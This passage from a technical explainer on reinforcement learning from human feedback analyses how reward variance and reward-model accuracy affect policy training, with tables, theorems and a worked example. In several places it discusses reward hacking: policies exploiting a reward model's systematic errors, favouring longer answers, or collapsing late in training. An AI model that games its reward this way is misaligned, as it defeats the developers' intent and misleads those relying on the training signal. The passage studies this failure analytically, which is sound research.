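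| CNN/Daily Mail, summaries | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| DailyDialog, conversation | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IMDB, positive film reviews | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If low reward variance holds back reinforcement learning in particular, low-variance prompts should change little under PPO but as much as other prompts under supervised finetuning. The results on NarrativeQA and ToTTo fit this prediction well. On IMDB, both correlations were 0.72 because most low-variance prompts already had high rewards, so neither method changed them much. The comparison between the two methods therefore matters more than either correlation alone. CommonGen is weaker evidence because its two correlations, 0.18 and 0.07, are close.

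Part of the PPO correlation may come from measurement noise. An average over ten outputs is noisier when the rewards are more spread out. If their standard deviation is 0.2, the expected gap between two such averages is about 0.07, even if finetuning has changed nothing. This matters most for NarrativeQA, where PPO barely changed the average reward. The correlation of 0.48 there can't mean that the high-variance prompts made good overall progress.

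The comparison between datasets doesn't have this problem. For each dataset, Razin and colleagues took the 10th percentile of the initial reward standard deviation across prompts, leaving out prompts whose average reward was already above 0.9. The lower this percentile was, the further PPO fell behind supervised finetuning. PPO was 0.39 behind on NarrativeQA and 0.21 behind on ToTTo, but slightly ahead on IWSLT, DailyDialog and IMDB. The trend was similar at the 1st, 5th and 15th percentiles, and with a variant of PPO designed for language.

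Still, seven datasets are not many, and reinforcement learning can fail on an unfamiliar task for more than one reason. The model may sample good outputs too rarely to give a good estimate of the gradient, which is the classic exploration problem. The KL penalty may also contribute. Ramamurthy and colleagues had already found that NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen needed supervised finetuning first. They argued that when the initial model is bad at the task, penalizing the policy for moving away from it pushes the policy towards nonsense. On ToTTo and CommonGen, their policies learned to repeat parts of the prompt. Razin and colleagues kept the benchmark's default hyperparameters, so their GRUE results can't rule out this explanation.

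### Taking exploration out of the picture

To separate these causes, Razin and colleagues turned to classification, where a model has so few possible outputs that an algorithm can look up the reward of every label and compute the exact gradient. They used a small multilayer perceptron on MNIST (handwritten digits), the image network ResNet18 on CIFAR10 (photographs in ten classes), and the small language model BERT-mini on STS-B (pairs of sentences with a similarity score, rounded to six values).

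The low-variance inputs came from changing which labels counted as correct between pretraining and finetuning. During pretraining, each image had five correct labels, four of them chosen at random, and each sentence pair had three. The network learned to spread its probability roughly evenly over those labels and to give the rest almost none. During finetuning, each input had a single correct label, with a reward of 1, and every other label had a reward of −1. For 90% of the inputs, the correct label was one of the pretraining labels. An image's correct label then started with a probability of about 0.2, which gives a reward standard deviation of 0.8. For the other 10%, the correct label came from outside the pretraining set. The network almost never output it, so nearly all outputs had a reward of −1 and the standard deviation was close to zero.

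Reinforcement finetuning easily raised the reward on the 90% group. On the 10% group, it failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, over 5,000 passes through the data. Supervised finetuning quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups. Other learning rates made no noticeable difference, and plain stochastic gradient descent did even worse than Adam.

Razin and colleagues also tested whether the low starting reward caused the stall. They raised the reward for wrong labels on the low-variance inputs from −1 to 0.5, so that these inputs began with an average reward of about 0.5. Training stalled in the same way.

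These experiments are the strongest causal evidence in the paper. The gradient was exact and the objective had no KL penalty, so neither poor exploration nor the penalty could have caused the stall. But the experiments cover only the case where the better output is rare. They don't separate the effect of low reward variance from the effect of that output's small probability, and they don't test a reward model that gives common outputs nearly equal scores.

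### Three remedies that failed and one that worked

Razin and colleagues tried three standard remedies on the GRUE datasets with the most low-variance prompts: a higher learning rate, a higher temperature, and an entropy bonus. A higher temperature divides the logits by a number above 1 before the softmax, which flattens the probabilities. An entropy bonus is an extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. The table shows the best average training reward for each remedy among the settings they tried.

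| | NarrativeQA | ToTTo | CommonGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default settings | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.164 |
| PPO, higher learning rate | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.112 |
| PPO, higher temperature | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.147 |
| PPO, larger entropy bonus | 0.080 | 0.061 | 0.009 |
| Supervised finetuning alone | 0.493 | 0.305 | 0.224 |
| Supervised finetuning, then PPO | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.265 |

A higher learning rate, a higher temperature and an entropy bonus all failed to beat the default. A higher learning rate leaves the low-variance prompts with the same small share of each update. Temperature and the entropy bonus change the policy's outputs, but T5 samples from some 32,000 tokens at each step, and few of them lead to useful text. Flattening the probabilities mostly produces more bad text, and if all of it scores equally badly, the reward variance stays low.

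Later work on larger models has confirmed that a plain entropy bonus works poorly. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a coefficient of 0.005 made the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B explode, while 0.001 did not. *TRE* (2026) suggests that long outputs are a cause. If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the reasoning, only about 14% of 2,000-token answers stay on track. A bonus that spreads probability over only a reduced set of tokens for each context may work better. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), such a bonus helped in a toy problem where the ordinary one didn't.

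Supervised finetuning before PPO, by contrast, raised the NarrativeQA reward from 0.101 to 0.537, but supervised finetuning alone reached 0.493. PPO then added 0.044, and only 0.007 on the test set. On ToTTo, PPO added about 0.07 when it started from the pretrained model and 0.04 after supervised finetuning. The full-length runs therefore show that demonstrations are valuable, but not that they make the later reinforcement learning much more effective.

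A smaller-scale version of the experiment gives better evidence. Razin and colleagues cut supervised finetuning on NarrativeQA to 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled inputs. The resulting model scored noticeably worse than the fully finetuned one, but it had low reward variance on far fewer prompts than the pretrained model. After PPO, its reward was about 0.516, which is 96% of what the full pipeline reached and more than supervised finetuning alone achieved with all the labels. Evidently, most of the labelled inputs were unnecessary once the policy could produce some outputs that scored better than others.

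### What larger models have confirmed

Developers have since run into the same kind of stall with newer models. *Cell-o1* (2025) describes training a model to identify cell types. Without demonstrations, the pretrained model kept making formatting errors and choosing wrong labels, so its rewards were zero or negative and the policy stagnated. Supervised finetuning ended the stall. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), every attempt to train the base version of Llama 3.2 directly with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic card game failed, because the model didn't follow instructions well enough. DeepSeek had found supervised finetuning unnecessary, but it used a different base model.

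Differences in the initial policy probably explain much of this disagreement. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that supervised finetuning helps reinforcement learning mainly when the base model is weak, and can do harm when it is strong. That fits the variance account, since a strong model already produces a mixture of good and bad answers. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), training a search agent on demonstrations first prevented occasional collapses into garbled output but did not improve the final score.

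The demonstrations don't have to be correct. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports an experiment in which some copies of Llama-3.2-3B first trained on correct solutions to Countdown, a number puzzle, and others on incorrect solutions that used the same habits, such as backtracking. After reinforcement learning, both groups did equally well. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes first training Qwen3-4B-Base on only 2,000 examples, which the model had written and the researchers had filtered. They wanted to stop unstable behavior such as mixing languages, so this is not a test of reward variance, but it shows how little a useful first phase can require.

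More supervised finetuning does not always help the reinforcement learning that follows. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that repeating fewer examples for more epochs can raise a model's score after supervised finetuning without a matching gain from reinforcement learning. The survey also cites a finding that early checkpoints make better starting points for reinforcement learning. This may be because long supervised finetuning concentrates the policy on a few similar outputs, which lowers its reward variance again.

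Evidence from models of up to 32 billion parameters also suggests that reinforcement learning makes little progress on problems the initial policy always fails. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. Problems that the starting model had answered wrongly in all eight tries contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the improvement, after subtracting the reverse cases. Eight wrong answers all get the same reward, so the algorithm has no difference in reward to learn from. In a separate training run on an 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate on a problem rose only after the model had sampled a correct answer to it.

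*KARL* (2026), a report on training search agents, gives the clearest counterexample. Its developers removed from training every prompt that the starting model had solved in all or none of 16 attempts. After one round of reinforcement learning, 37.2% of the never-solved prompts had become partly solved. A few of these may have been lucky draws, but real progress is consistent with the theorem, which limits the gradient from a prompt's own rewards. Training on other prompts changes the same parameters. Razin and colleagues ruled out this effect in their classification experiments by choosing the finetuning labels at random, so that learning one image's label didn't help predict another's. Their stalls are therefore likely to be more severe than those of a policy training on many related tasks.

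None of the rewards in the 2023 experiments came from a model of human preferences. Text-matching metrics give similar scores to outputs that all miss the reference, but a learned reward model can also give similar scores to outputs that people would rate very differently. Razin and colleagues left open how a reward model's data and training objective affect the problem. In 2025, Razin and colleagues found that reward variance also correlated with training speed when the rewards came from learned reward models, in experiments on policies of up to 3 billion parameters.

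## The 2024 finding that better-ranked reward models did not train better policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first public benchmark for this purpose, with a leaderboard of more than 80 models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected output, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The final score averages the accuracies for chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, with some weight for older preference datasets.

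In most pairs, one answer is better for a clear reason. For example, a working program is paired with a copy that has a bug, or a refusal with a dangerous answer. One set pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from the far weaker Alpaca 7B. For most policies, all these outputs are off-policy.

The alternative to *RewardBench* is to train a policy with each reward model and judge the results. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this test as expensive, noisy and dependent on the choice of algorithm and hyperparameters. *RewardBench* is much cheaper, but choosing from a leaderboard makes sense only if higher accuracy leads to a better policy, which Lambert and colleagues did not claim to have shown. They called linking the scores to usefulness in RLHF a crucial next step and left open which distribution of scores suits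 reinforcement learning. By October 2024, four groups had tested the link.

### Nineteen points of accuracy, one point of policy

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, they trained one on UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset, and the other on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five more datasets. They then used each reward model to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy, Tülu 2, with PPO. The policy averaged 56.8 on 11 benchmarks before this training.

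They also tested the reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N outputs (here 16) and the reward model picks one, with no training. The best-of-16 average covers fewer benchmarks than the PPO average, so the two columns aren't comparable.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | PPO average | PPO, grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
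| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

All four reward models improved the policy by about five points. Their RewardBench scores differ by almost 19 points, but the average scores of the resulting policies differ by only 1.2. The most accurate reward model trained the weakest policy, though four policies are too few to establish a negative relation, and gaps this small could be noise. The average is also an insensitive measure, because preference training hardly changes factual knowledge and the policy's safety score was already 91.8 at the start. On math, the larger UltraFeedback reward model made a clear difference.

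Ivison and colleagues suspected that weaker reward models generalize poorly to prompts unlike their training data, and tested this by changing the prompts used in PPO. With a 70B reward model and prompts from the math benchmark's own training set, their best policy rose from 46% to 62% on that benchmark. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse on any prompts from outside UltraFeedback. But mixing math and coding prompts into the general set slightly lowered the overall average for all four reward models. Prompt mismatch can therefore explain part of the math results, but not why the average barely moved.

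### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, all below a billion parameters, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Varying how long these reward models trained gave accuracies of 0.49 to 0.69 for relevance, 0.64 to 0.77 for factuality and 0.44 to 0.70 for completeness. The best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model in all three tasks and at all three sizes.

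The study's weak point is how it measured which policy was best. Three further reward models judged the policies, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. These are barely higher than the accuracies of the best reward models under test, so much of the difference between two policies may come from the judges' mistakes. The published settings list a single random seed. A result of this kind is also likely by chance, because if accuracy made no difference, the most accurate of ten reward models would train the best policy only one time in ten.

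Chen and colleagues attribute the paradox to overfitting. The reward models' accuracies were measured on test sets, so they would already reflect ordinary overfitting. The models might still have failed on the new outputs that the policy generated during PPO. Checking this would have required measuring their accuracy on those outputs, which the group left to future work.

The paper's plots give an early hint of a different explanation. For relevance and completeness, the rewards from the best teacher varied more than those from the most accurate reward model, but for factuality they varied less. The plots follow rewards over a whole training run, so this variation can include differences between prompts and between stages of training and is not a clean measure of reward variance.

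### A ground truth that researchers can compute

Noisy judges are avoidable if a reward model serves as the ground truth. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on data with a different share of the preference labels flipped. Each of the ten took a turn as the ground truth while the other nine acted as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. The researchers optimized the policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with best-of-N or with PPO and no KL penalty. They then computed how much of the possible improvement the proxy had delivered:

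$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{truth}})-J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected ground truth reward and $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. Of the other two policies, one comes from optimizing the proxy and the other from optimizing the ground truth, with identical settings. A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the ground truth.

Accuracy on RewardBench pairs did predict this ratio, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Still, proxies of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

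The mismatch between benchmark outputs and on-policy outputs may explain this finding. Wen and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy on outputs from the initial policy. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, to 0.65, and fell for best-of-N, to 0.64, which is at most weak support. But PPO changes the policy, so outputs from the initial policy soon stop being on-policy. The mismatch explanation also fits their finding that, for PPO, accuracy was most informative on pairs that set a top-ranked output against a middling one, since such choices become more common as the policy improves.

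Scoring five outputs per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. Replacing accuracy with other measures of agreement, such as rank correlations, helped only a little more. Nearly all of these measures ignore how far apart the scores are. Pearson correlation does use the numerical scores, but dividing every score by 100 doesn't change it.

The design itself makes the effect of score gaps hard to see. Suppose the original labels are all correct and someone flips a share $\alpha$ of them. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when $\sigma(g) = 1-\alpha$, so the ideal gap between the scores of a good and a bad output is

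$$g = \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

With 5% of labels flipped the gap is 2.9, and with 30% it is 0.85. Flipping labels therefore probably both made the reward models less accurate and brought their scores closer together. The correlation between accuracy and policy quality could partly reflect either change.

Wen and colleagues blame the remaining differences on reward hacking, which they call overoptimization. In the simplest case the proxy is the ground truth plus independent noise, $r_{\mathrm{RM}} = r_{\mathrm{G}} + z$. Choosing outputs with high proxy rewards then partly selects for lucky noise. If both terms are normally distributed with variances $\sigma_{\mathrm{G}}^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

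$$d = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{G}}^2}{\sigma_{\mathrm{G}}^2+\sigma_z^2}$$

points of ground truth reward. They worked out the relation between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but it also has a closed form, in which $\pi$ is the usual constant:

$$\mathrm{acc} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}.$$

An accuracy of 60% gives $d = 0.10$, 75% gives 0.5, and 90% gives 0.90. In this idealized case, the loss from noise depends only on accuracy.

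Since the ground truth was known, the group could compare this curve with real best-of-N results, and the results for some proxies were far from it. With one ground truth, its reward hardly dropped however hard they optimized the proxies, while with another it fell noticeably for almost every proxy. Independent noise can't produce that contrast when accuracies are similar. Real reward models make systematic errors, and a policy that finds a type of output the reward model overrates can exploit it repeatedly, even if such outputs appear in very few test pairs.

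### Rankings without scores

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judges instead of simulated ones. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 outputs for each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the output that a reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and an output at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They then trained one policy on each reward model's dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen outputs more probable relative to rejected ones without reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers, then cast 12,190 votes.

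The table shows five of the resulting Arena scores alongside the reward models' RewardBench scores, as listed in *Think Twice* (2025). The untrained starting model scored 1178 on Arena.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 92.0 | 1172 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
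| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 1173 |

The four reward models that scored above 90 trained policies that people liked no better than the starting model, while InternLM2-7B, which had the lowest accuracy in the table, clearly improved the policy. Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and Arena scores for their top models. In these five rows, the trend depends almost entirely on InternLM2-7B, because the other four policies are practically tied.

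The paper offers two explanations. Benchmarks often create rejected outputs artificially, for instance by inserting an error or altering the prompt, so the pairs don't resemble what a reward model sees in training. Evaluation can also be too coarse. When the paper used a reward model to rank 20 chatbots, the ranking's agreement with people's ranking had almost no relation to the Arena scores of the trained policies. The best predictor of those scores was accuracy on individual pairs of real chatbot answers labeled by Arena voters, with a correlation of 0.77. The comparison of these measures covered only nine policies.

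Low reward variance can't explain this result, because DPO used only the reward model's rankings, not its scores. Dividing every reward by 1,000 would have left the rankings, datasets and trained policies unchanged. If a reward model with an excellent RewardBench score trained a poor policy here, its ranking of that policy's outputs must have been less useful than the benchmark suggested. At least part of the 2024 finding therefore comes from measuring accuracy on the wrong pairs.

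### The case for accuracy

A defender of accuracy can accept most of these findings. The strong form of the paradox comes from experiments with small models and judges that were often wrong. Ivison and colleagues compared policies on an average score that could hardly change, and Frick and colleagues chose reward models that were all good by the same standard. A narrow range of accuracies weakens any correlation with the results, just as height predicts little among professional basketball players. Wen and colleagues deliberately covered a wide range of label quality and found a moderately strong positive correlation.

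Choosing better test pairs helps too. Frick and colleagues' correlation of 0.77 is evidence for this, but it is very uncertain because it comes from nine policies (a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95). They also selected the measure from many candidates, and the test pairs and final votes came from the same website. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, reports a higher correlation with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the prompts used for training predicts improvement far better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench.

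Accuracy is sometimes not enough evidence that a reward model is good. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an output. On one benchmark, their accuracies all lay between 73% and 76% and correlated only weakly (0.37) with the quality of the policies trained with them. A stricter score that also checks the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. A reward model that picks the right output for a bad reason may well pick wrongly once the policy's outputs change.

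But small models can't be the whole explanation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes RLHF with reward models of up to 72 billion parameters. Larger reward models trained better policies, but those with higher RewardBench scores did not reliably do so. The 7B reward model encouraged longer answers, a form of reward hacking that a difference of a few points in accuracy did not reveal. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) call high accuracy necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF training.

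Which reward model trains the better policy can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares an off-the-shelf reward model with a version trained for the job. Both have 4 billion parameters and reason before they answer. The policy trained with the second version reached a higher peak rating, 803, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the off-the-shelf version. A comparison at a single step can reverse the order of two reward models if one of the policies is hacking its reward or learning slowly.

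### No mechanism for slow teaching

The explanations offered in 2024 mostly concern ranking errors. A reward model may rank unfamiliar prompts badly, overfit its training data, misjudge on-policy outputs or overrate some outputs that the policy then exploits. These explanations all imply that a reward model with no ranking errors would be a good teacher, so they predict no trouble with Narrow, the reward model from the sky example, which ranks every output correctly but gives them all almost the same score.

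None of the four studies separated the effect of score gaps from that of ranking errors. Frick and colleagues discarded the gaps, Wen and colleagues probably changed both together, and the other two groups compared reward models that differed in several ways. Developers still had no measure they could compute before training to tell which of two equally accurate reward models would train a policy poorly, and no theory of why. Razin and colleagues addressed this question in 2025 with a theorem that relates training time to the reward variance under the initial policy.

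## The 2025 proof that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank every output correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly. They also proved that a reward model that ranks nearly every pair of outputs incorrectly can train the same policy quickly.

Policy gradient maximizes the proxy reward, and the theorems concern how long the expected ground truth reward takes to rise by a chosen amount. Speed matters because developers usually run RLHF for only a few passes over the prompts, partly to avoid reward hacking.

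### The idealized setting

As in the 2023 theorem, all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Training follows gradient flow,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \nabla\phi(\theta),$$

where $\phi$ is the RLHF objective, KL penalty included, and the starting point is the initial policy. With a small learning rate $\eta$, one unit of time corresponds to about $1/\eta$ gradient steps. The gradient is exact, not estimated from samples.

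Theorem 1 covers any policy that generates one token at a time with a softmax, whatever its network architecture. Theorems 2 and 3 cover only tabular policies, which have a separate logit for every output, because they have to show that some training run is fast as well as rule out fast training in other cases, which is all Theorem 1 has to do. Fast training is hard to guarantee for a neural network because the RLHF objective isn't concave and gradient ascent can run into plateaus.

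### A lower limit on training time

Let $\Delta$ be the desired gain in expected reward on a prompt $x$, and $t_\Delta$ the first moment at which the policy has achieved it. In its full form, Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues is

$$t_\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{1-e^{-\Delta/9},\; 1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{S}}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot\mid x')}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x',y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

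The expression in large brackets is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. $L$ is the maximum output length. $J$ is the maximum, over all prompts and all of training up to $t_\Delta$, of the same network sensitivity that appears in the 2023 bound. The term with the KL coefficient $\beta$ rarely matters. For a gain of 0.5, it becomes the smaller of the two terms only when $\beta$ exceeds 42.

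The exponent of −1/3 sets how strongly low variance slows training. If the average reward variance falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, a thousandfold drop, the bound rises by a factor of $1000^{1/3} = 10$.

The gain can be measured with any bounded reward function, whether the proxy, the ground truth or one unrelated to both, and on any prompt, even one outside the training set. The result is this general because the proof shows that the parameters barely move, so the policy's behavior can't change much.

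### Why a small initial gradient is not enough

The 2023 bound of Razin and colleagues already implied a small gradient at the start of training, but a small gradient can grow. For example, if the objective is $\theta^2/2$ and training starts at $\theta = \varepsilon$, the initial gradient is $\varepsilon$. Gradient flow then gives $\theta(t) = \varepsilon e^t$, which reaches 1 after $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ units of time. With an initial gradient of one millionth, this takes about 14 units. The gradient grows at the same relative rate however small it is at first, because the curvature of this objective is 1 everywhere.

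A softmax policy with low reward variance has almost no curvature to help it. Take the $k$-th derivative of the expected reward. As in the policy gradient, subtracting a baseline $b$ changes nothing:

$$\nabla^k V = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla^k\pi(y) = \sum_y \big(r(y)-b\big)\,\nabla^k\pi(y).$$

If $b$ is the current expected reward, the factor in brackets is the advantage, so the advantages are the weights in every derivative. When the likely outputs all have tiny advantages, the gradient, the curvature and the higher derivatives are small.

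The proof doesn't go through these derivatives one by one. Instead it tracks the average reward variance during training, $v(t)$. The gradient bound limits the speed of the parameters:

$$\Big\|\frac{d\theta}{dt}\Big\| \le 12LJ\,v^{1/3}.$$

The constant is 12 here, compared with 6 in 2023, because the KL penalty widens the range of the effective rewards. Moving the parameters by a distance of 1 changes the log-probability of an output by at most $2LJ$. The variance is an average of squared advantages with those probabilities as weights, so its relative growth rate is at most $2LJ$ times the speed:

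$$\frac{dv}{dt} \le 24L^2J^2\,v^{4/3}.$$

The shift in the expected reward adds nothing to this, and the KL penalty can only slow the growth. In the example of $\theta^2/2$, the relative growth rate was constant. Here its limit is proportional to $v^{1/3}$, so lower variance also means slower growth. Solving the inequality gives

$$v(t) \le \frac{v(0)}{\big(1-8L^2J^2\,v(0)^{1/3}\,t\big)^3},$$

and adding up the speed over time limits the total distance:

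$$\|\theta(t)-\theta(0)\| \le \frac{3}{2LJ}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-8L^2J^2\,v(0)^{1/3}\,t}.$$

The expected value of any reward function changes by at most $6LJ$ per unit of distance. The gain is therefore at most 9 times the logarithm. Setting this bound equal to $\Delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the theorem.

With a KL penalty, $v$ is the variance of the penalized reward, which is the reward minus $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. At the start the two policies are identical and the extra term is zero, so $v(0)$ is the ordinary reward variance. The extra term could grow without limit as an output's probability approaches zero. A separate lemma shows that the penalized rewards stay between −8 and 8 for long enough, which is where the term with $\beta$ comes from.

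The exponent of −1/3 comes from the 2/3 power in the 2023 bound, which a more direct argument avoids. Putting the direct bound of $2LJ$ times the standard deviation through the same steps gives

$$t_\Delta \ge \frac{1-e^{-\Delta/2}}{2L^2J^2}\cdot v(0)^{-1/2}$$

for any KL coefficient. A thousandfold drop in variance then raises the bound about 32-fold. Razin and colleagues prove a bound with this exponent for tabular policies, where it holds for each prompt separately:

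$$t_\Delta \ge \frac{2|\mathcal{S}|\,(1-e^{-\Delta/2})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot\mid x)}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)]}}.$$

The number of training prompts, $|\mathcal{S}|$, appears because the objective averages over prompts, which divides each prompt's contribution to the gradient by $|\mathcal{S}|$.

None of these bounds can predict real training times. For 500-token outputs, the $L^2$ factor alone multiplies the denominator by 250,000. $J$ also depends on the path training takes, so a network that becomes much more sensitive during training could avoid the slowdown. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt it matters in practice, because reward variance closely tracked training speed in their experiments.

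Theorem 1 has a further weakness because it uses the average reward variance over prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten has a reward variance of 0.5 and the rest have none. The average is 0.05, which is not especially low, so the theorem does not rule out improvement on all ten prompts, including the nine that supply no gradient of their own. This can happen when the policy shares parameters across prompts, and it did for some of the never-solved prompts in *KARL*.

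### One accurate and one inaccurate reward model

Theorem 2 compares two reward models on the same tabular policy. Choose any initial policy, any number $T \ge 1$, and any output $y^+$ whose ground truth reward exceeds the initial expected reward by more than $\Delta$. Then there is a perfectly accurate reward model for which

$$t_\Delta \ge 2|\mathcal{S}|\,(1-e^{-\Delta/2})\cdot T,$$

and another, with an accuracy of at most $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$, for which

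$$t_\Delta \le \frac{4|\mathcal{S}|}{(1-\rho)^4}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\theta(0)}(y^+\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\rho}\right), \qquad \rho=\frac{V_{\mathrm{G}}(0)+\Delta+1}{r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y^+)+1}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible outputs, and accuracy counts all pairs equally. $V_{\mathrm{G}}(0)$ is the initial expected ground truth reward. Once $y^+$ has probability $\rho$, the policy has achieved the gain even if every other output has the worst possible reward. Since $T$ appears only in the first bound, the accurate reward model can be slower by any factor.

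The proof is constructive, and an example with four outputs is enough to follow it. The example uses the earlier prompt about the blue sky, with gibberish added as a fourth output. This time the policy rarely writes the best answer. The two reward models are named Exact and Crude.

| Output | Initial probability | Ground truth reward | Exact | Crude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and simple | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
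| B, correct but full of jargon | 0.45 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| C, wrong | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| D, gibberish | 0.000001 | −1 | 0 | 0.03 |

Exact follows the recipe for the slow reward model, which ranks the outputs correctly but keeps all their rewards within $1/T$ of one another (here $T$ is 100). Crude follows the recipe for the fast one, which gives $y^+$ (here A) a reward of 1 and every other output a reward between 0 and A's initial probability, in any order. Crude ranks B, C and D in reverse, so it gets only the three pairs that include A right, out of six, for an accuracy of 0.5. With 1,000 outputs, the same recipe would get 999 of 499,500 pairs right, an accuracy of 0.002.

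The reward variance is 0.087 under Crude and 0.0000087 under Exact, 10,000 times lower.

If we leave out the KL penalty and assume this is the only prompt, each logit moves at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. The expected reward under Crude is initially 0.1135, so A's logit rises at $0.1\times 0.8865 = 0.089$, while B's falls at 0.047 and C's at 0.042. D's logit hardly moves, because the policy almost never produces D. Under Exact, A's logit rises at 0.00089, while B's falls at 0.00042 and C's at 0.00047.

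The example makes the two runs easy to compare. Apart from D, Exact's rewards are Crude's divided by 100, with B and C swapped. Since B and C start out equally likely, A's probability $p$ takes the same path in both runs, but at a hundredth of the speed under Exact. To a very good approximation, under Crude,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 1.48\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

| Probability of A | Expected ground truth reward | Time under Crude | Time under Exact |
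|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 4.6 | 460 |
| 0.3 | 0.125 | 6.6 | 660 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 9.0 | 900 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 18 | 1,800 |

A gain of 0.5 takes 9 units of time under Crude, the inaccurate reward model, and 900 under the perfect one. Crude's mistakes make C slightly more likely than B when A reaches a probability of 0.5, even though B has the higher ground truth reward. This lowers the expected ground truth reward by only about 0.001, because both outputs are losing probability to A.

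The general proof of the fast half works the same way. Every other output has a reward below A's initial probability, and therefore below the policy's initial expected reward. The expected reward can only rise during training, so the other outputs' advantages stay negative and only A gains. A's probability then grows at least in proportion to its own square, so it takes a time of order $1/p$ to become large from a small starting value $p$.

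The theorem's bounds are far from the actual times. In this example, the bounds are at least 44 for Exact and at most about 3,600 for Crude, which don't prove that Crude is faster. But $T$ can be chosen freely. Making Exact's rewards differ by at most 0.0001 raises its guaranteed minimum time to about 4,400 and leaves Crude's maximum unchanged.

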